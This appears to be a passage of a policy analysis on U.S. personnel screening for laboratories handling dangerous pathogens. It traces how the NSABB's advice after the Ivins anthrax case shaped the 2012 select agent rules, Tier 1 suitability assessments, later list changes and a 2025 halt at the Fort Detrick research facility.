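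The other reading is that Ivins looks detectable mainly because the panel already knew whom to examine. He had passed the vetting then in force, and he hid his obsessions even from his family. Some of the clues seem significant only in retrospect. *New Standard for Justice*, a 2011 blog post by emptywheel, mocks one of them, the question marks Ivins put beside questions on a form in 1987. The panel also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many other laboratory workers had similar psychiatric histories and never harmed anyone.

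The panel makes a better case that the attacks could have been prevented than that they could have been anticipated. If Ivins's history was as serious as the panel reported, a competent reviewer could have refused him access without predicting the anthrax letters. The number of harmless scientists the same standard would exclude is unknown, but it is central to the case for a national programme. Ivins also worked in an Army laboratory that was already supposed to vet its staff, so his case is evidence of how badly such vetting can work. A national PRP would mostly have extended it to universities.

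## What did the board recommend instead, and what became of it?

The board made five recommendations, the first of which was not to create a national personnel reliability program. It also recommended a stronger security risk assessment, a "culture of responsibility" in laboratories, discussion led by professional societies, and a list of select agents that was shorter or divided into tiers. The government adopted much of this in rules issued on 5 October 2012. But the rules also required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess the suitability of their staff, which the board had wanted to leave to each institution.

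### The route to the 2012 rules

On 9 January 2009, while the board was still designing an "optimal PRP", President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13486. It set up a separate working group, led by the defence and health departments, on how laboratories should guard select agents against theft, misuse and diversion. In July 2010 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which required the health secretary to designate a top tier, called Tier 1, of the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential to cause mass casualties or devastate the economy.

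The second order also created the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, made up of government experts from 15 federal departments, agencies and offices. Academic scientists had dominated the board's working group, and the new panel was more willing to ask for screening. Its *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) describes a suitable person as reliable, loyal, honest, emotionally stable and free of conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion. These traits resemble those the board had listed as desirable, some of which it had found extremely hard to measure. The panel still wanted every laboratory with Tier 1 agents to have a process for judging its staff before and after they got access.

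The panel made its advice public in June 2011. The government proposed new rules that October and issued the final ones a year later. CDC said in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) that its provisions on staff drew on the panel, the board, the National Research Council and the working group set up in 2009, among others. It is therefore hard to tell how much the board contributed.

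### No national PRP, but a duty to assess suitability

Instead of a national PRP, the board wanted each institution to review its own employment practices and decide whether to add further measures, up to a formal PRP. Institutions that added measures were to monitor their costs and effectiveness, so that others could judge whether a national programme was worthwhile. This was a sensible way to get the evidence the board lacked, but there is little sign that anyone collected it.

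The government never created a national PRP. But under the 2012 rules, people must pass the SRA and undergo a suitability assessment by their institution before they can have access to a Tier 1 agent, and the institution must keep assessing them while they have access. The assessment requirement took effect in April 2013. The laboratory's security plan must set out its procedures, including ways for people to report their own problems and worrying behaviour by colleagues, and training in how to do so. Staff with access must also attend a yearly briefing on the insider threat.

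Much of this follows the board's advice. The extra duties apply only to the top tier, and each institution decides what to examine and who passes. CDC deliberately kept the wording broad because the laboratories it regulates differ so much. However, assessment is compulsory, which the board did not recommend. Its advice would have let a university that was satisfied with its hiring leave things as they were, but since 2013 any university holding a Tier 1 agent has had to carry out assessments.

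The government tried to put the board's language into law. The proposed rule would have required approved staff to be "trustworthy and behaving in a manner that upholds public health and safety", nearly the same wording the board had offered as a goal for every institution. Commenters objected that this was subjective and hard to enforce, and the agency agreed and removed it. The final rule requires a procedure but does not define who is suitable, so a laboratory could probably comply with a fairly minimal procedure.

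Other commenters feared that the assessments would create paperwork without improving security, or would force employers to break privacy laws and union contracts. CDC replied that many laboratories already met the requirements and would only need to document what they did. It expected no significant extra cost but gave no measurements.

The government went much further for smallpox virus. Anyone with independent, unescorted access to it must hold a Top Secret clearance. The agency had first proposed this for everyone with any access, but narrowed it because it would have excluded foreign collaborators, such as those from the World Health Organization. The board's worry that clearances would deter academics hardly applies to smallpox, since the only official American stock is at the CDC.

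### Changes to the Security Risk Assessment

The board suggested four improvements to the SRA, and the government's response to them was patchy.

The first recommendation was to make the FBI's six-monthly cross-checks of approved people a formal part of the process, so that the bureau could not quietly drop them. For foreign nationals, the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel wanted a stronger system that would compare a person's details with terrorist and immigration databases whenever those records changed. The 2012 rules addressed the same concern by shortening approvals from five years to three, as the 2009 working group had recommended. Commenters expected delays and extra work, but the agencies had been using the shorter interval since June 2011 and had noticed no added burden. The rule is stricter than the U.S. Code, which still requires a new check only every five years.

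The board also wanted to bar people reasonably suspected of domestic terrorism. This recommendation seems not to have been adopted. The Federal Select Agent Program's current list of restricted persons covers members and agents of terrorist organisations, but not individuals suspected of domestic terrorism who have no such affiliation. Congress set the barred categories by statute, which makes them harder to change than the interval between checks.

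The board recommended screening foreign researchers as rigorously as people born in the United States, without making the process so slow that it hurt recruitment. These aims conflict because American databases may hold little about a person's life abroad. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel suggested that the Justice Department look into getting a criminal record check from the home country of anyone applying for access to Tier 1 agents. Either the applicant would supply it, or a State Department security officer in that country would try to obtain it.

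The fourth improvement concerned the FBI's form, which asks whether an applicant has been "adjudicated as a mental defective", a phrase few people understand. The board wanted the form to include the definition used in firearms regulations. Under that definition, a diagnosis alone does not count; a court or other lawful authority must have found that the person, because of mental illness or a similar condition, is dangerous or cannot manage his or her own affairs. The panel made the same request, and the government proposed to define the term in the select agent rules. Commenters called the whole set of proposed definitions vague or too restrictive, and CDC dropped them all.

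The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel noticed a more serious weakness that the board had not listed, which was that the FBI relied on applicants to disclose their psychiatric history. The panel wanted the FBI to have access to the mental health records in the database used to check gun buyers. It also asked government lawyers whether existing law allowed the removal of someone who raised a national security concern but did not fit any barred category.

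### A culture of responsibility

The third recommendation was the main part of the board's alternative to a personnel reliability program, and it began with better hiring. Employers were to verify credentials, check public records of scientific misconduct and talk to previous employers, including biosafety staff, instead of trusting letters of reference.

The NSABB wanted everyone at an institution, including people with no access to select agents, to know how to report a colleague whose behaviour seemed wrong for select agent work. It expected most of the behaviour that worried colleagues to be temporary and caused by something like a divorce or a death in the family, and it did not want people to regard reporting as "snitching". It asked for protection for people who made honest reports and for people falsely reported out of a grudge. Junior staff might be afraid to report a supervisor,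 so they needed to know whom else they could tell.

The board also wanted people to be able to withdraw temporarily from select agent work because of illness, medication or stress, without stigma or punishment. This could help a conscientious person in trouble, but it offers little protection against someone like Ivins, who hid his condition from his employer.

The government then asked for practical detail, which the board supplied in September 2011 in its *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*. To prepare the guidance, the board held two round tables and a public consultation. It also heard from employment lawyers, personnel specialists and a representative of the panel that had examined Ivins's psychiatric records, the kind of briefing it had lacked in 2009.

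The guidance is more demanding than the 2009 report. It recommends that institutions run their own criminal background checks, ask a candidate's current supervisor for a reference and look for past concerns about biosecurity. New staff should attest that they understand the risks of the work. Institutions should also review everyone's performance regularly and let future employers see the reviews of people who have worked with select agents. Sharing reviews would help because an employer who is glad to see a troublesome scientist leave may say nothing to the next laboratory. But most of the hiring measures would have done little about Ivins in 2001, because he had already worked for the Army for 21 years.

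The board again declined to recommend mental health assessments, drug and alcohol tests, credit checks or polygraphs for wide use, particularly at universities. It said some duplicated the SRA, some raised legal or privacy problems, and some were expensive and unproven. Hearing about the Ivins case had not changed its position on national screening. That position is defensible, because a new psychological test would not have made investigators read the records they already had permission to see. But the Ivins panel's remedy, medical waivers that investigators actually use, was closer to the screening the board rejected than to the hiring practices it recommended.

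The NSABB said video monitoring and the two-person rule could be useful but did not recommend them for general use. Both can be costly and hard to run well, and may have unintended effects, so the board advised each institution to decide after assessing its own risks. The board should have given the two-person rule more support, at least for large laboratories, because Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night.

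### Professional societies and the agent list

In its fourth recommendation, the board asked scientific societies to keep discussing personnel reliability and to educate their members about the insider threat. This required no new rule and cost the government nothing. Such discussions took place, and one led to a report on personnel security by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, two associations of universities and the FBI (AAAS, APLU, AAU and FBI, 2014). It is unknown whether these discussions changed how laboratories behave.

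The government acted much more on the fifth recommendation. The board had complained that the same strict controls applied to every select agent, although the agents differ greatly in how dangerous they are and how easily someone could use them as weapons. This made research on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. The board asked for a shorter or tiered list and a simpler way to exempt weakened strains.

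More than 60 government experts scored all 82 agents then on the list against 20 criteria. For Tier 1, they mainly considered whether an agent could cause mass casualties or economic devastation, spread between hosts, infect in small doses and attract people who wanted a weapon. The health department's final rule put 11 agents and toxins in Tier 1, including the anthrax and plague bacteria and the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses. It removed or excluded 13 others from the list and added three, including the SARS coronavirus, which the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel had advised leaving off.

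The government adopted the board's proposed tiers, which the board had wanted mainly to ease restrictions on research with less dangerous agents. But the government kept most existing controls for the lower tier and added new ones for Tier 1. Scientists studying a lower-tier agent benefited little unless the government removed that agent from the list.

### The rules in 2026

The requirement to assess suitability appears to have changed little since 2012. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* advises laboratories to judge the "whole person" by weighing favourable and unfavourable facts together. A laboratory might check a candidate's work history, education, criminal record, professional licences and visa status. It might also ask referees about emotional stability, conflicting allegiances and vulnerability to coercion. Trying to hide an old offence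 may count against a candidate more than the offence itself. For people who already have access, the program suggests yearly performance reviews and periodic checks of criminal records and visas.

None of this overrides local employment or privacy law, so what an institution can ask varies by state. The positions on the main measures compare as follows.

| Measure | NSABB, 2011 | Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, for Tier 1 | Federal Select Agent Program, current guidance for Tier 1 |
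|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by colleagues | In favour | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Criminal record check by the institution | In favour | Suggested | Suggested |
| Credit check | Against wide use | Mandatory if the law allows | Optional |
| Drug test | Against wide use | No recommendation | Optional |
| Psychological or behavioural assessment | Against wide use | Only with evidence that it works for this purpose | Optional evaluation by an employee assistance counsellor |

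The board objected that researchers' finances vary too much for credit checks to mean anything. The panel's answer was to look at whether people pay their bills on time, which graduate students and professors can both do. That makes the results easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that late payers are more likely to steal a pathogen.

The latest change to the health department's list took effect on 16 January 2025 and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. As a result, laboratories that hold the virus must now assess their staff. The department had also proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1, but decided against it. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) left the other proposed changes to a separate rule. The department still has the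 board's 2009 report on the website of its preparedness agency.

In 2024, the most recent year with annual figures, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 people with active approval at 230 registered institutions, about a third fewer people than in December 2008. It denied access to 18 people. About 120 of the institutions were registered for Tier 1 agents, so they had to run suitability assessments. The summary figures do not include how many people those institutions turned away or removed, which would be the most useful number for judging the 2012 rules.

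Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, but they had also reported none between 2004 and 2010, before the assessments began, so the 2024 record cannot show that the assessments reduced thefts.

### The 2025 halt at Fort Detrick

On 29 April 2025 NIH stopped all experimental work at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, which studies Ebola and other dangerous viruses. Rep. Elfreth's office said personnel issues among contract staff had reportedly compromised safety and triggered the halt. A health department official told Fox News, in an account repeated by The Blaze, that a contract researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. The incident reportedly happened in early March, and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said he learned of it only weeks later. These are officials' allegations. Fox News also reported repeated safety violations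 at the facility, so the quarrel may not have been the only reason for the halt. In March 2026 Sen. Van Hollen's office (2026) published a letter that still raised questions about the laboratory's future.

If the account is accurate, this was a personnel failure in a high-containment laboratory but not an insider threat in the board's sense, because nobody is said to have stolen, misused or diverted a pathogen. It is unclear whether the contractor had access to a Tier 1 agent and had therefore undergone a suitability assessment. A background check would be unlikely to predict a quarrel. Colleagues and supervisors had a better chance of noticing trouble, as the board had argued. But the board had seen personal crises mostly as a reason for someone to take a break from the work, and this one allegedly led to sabotage.
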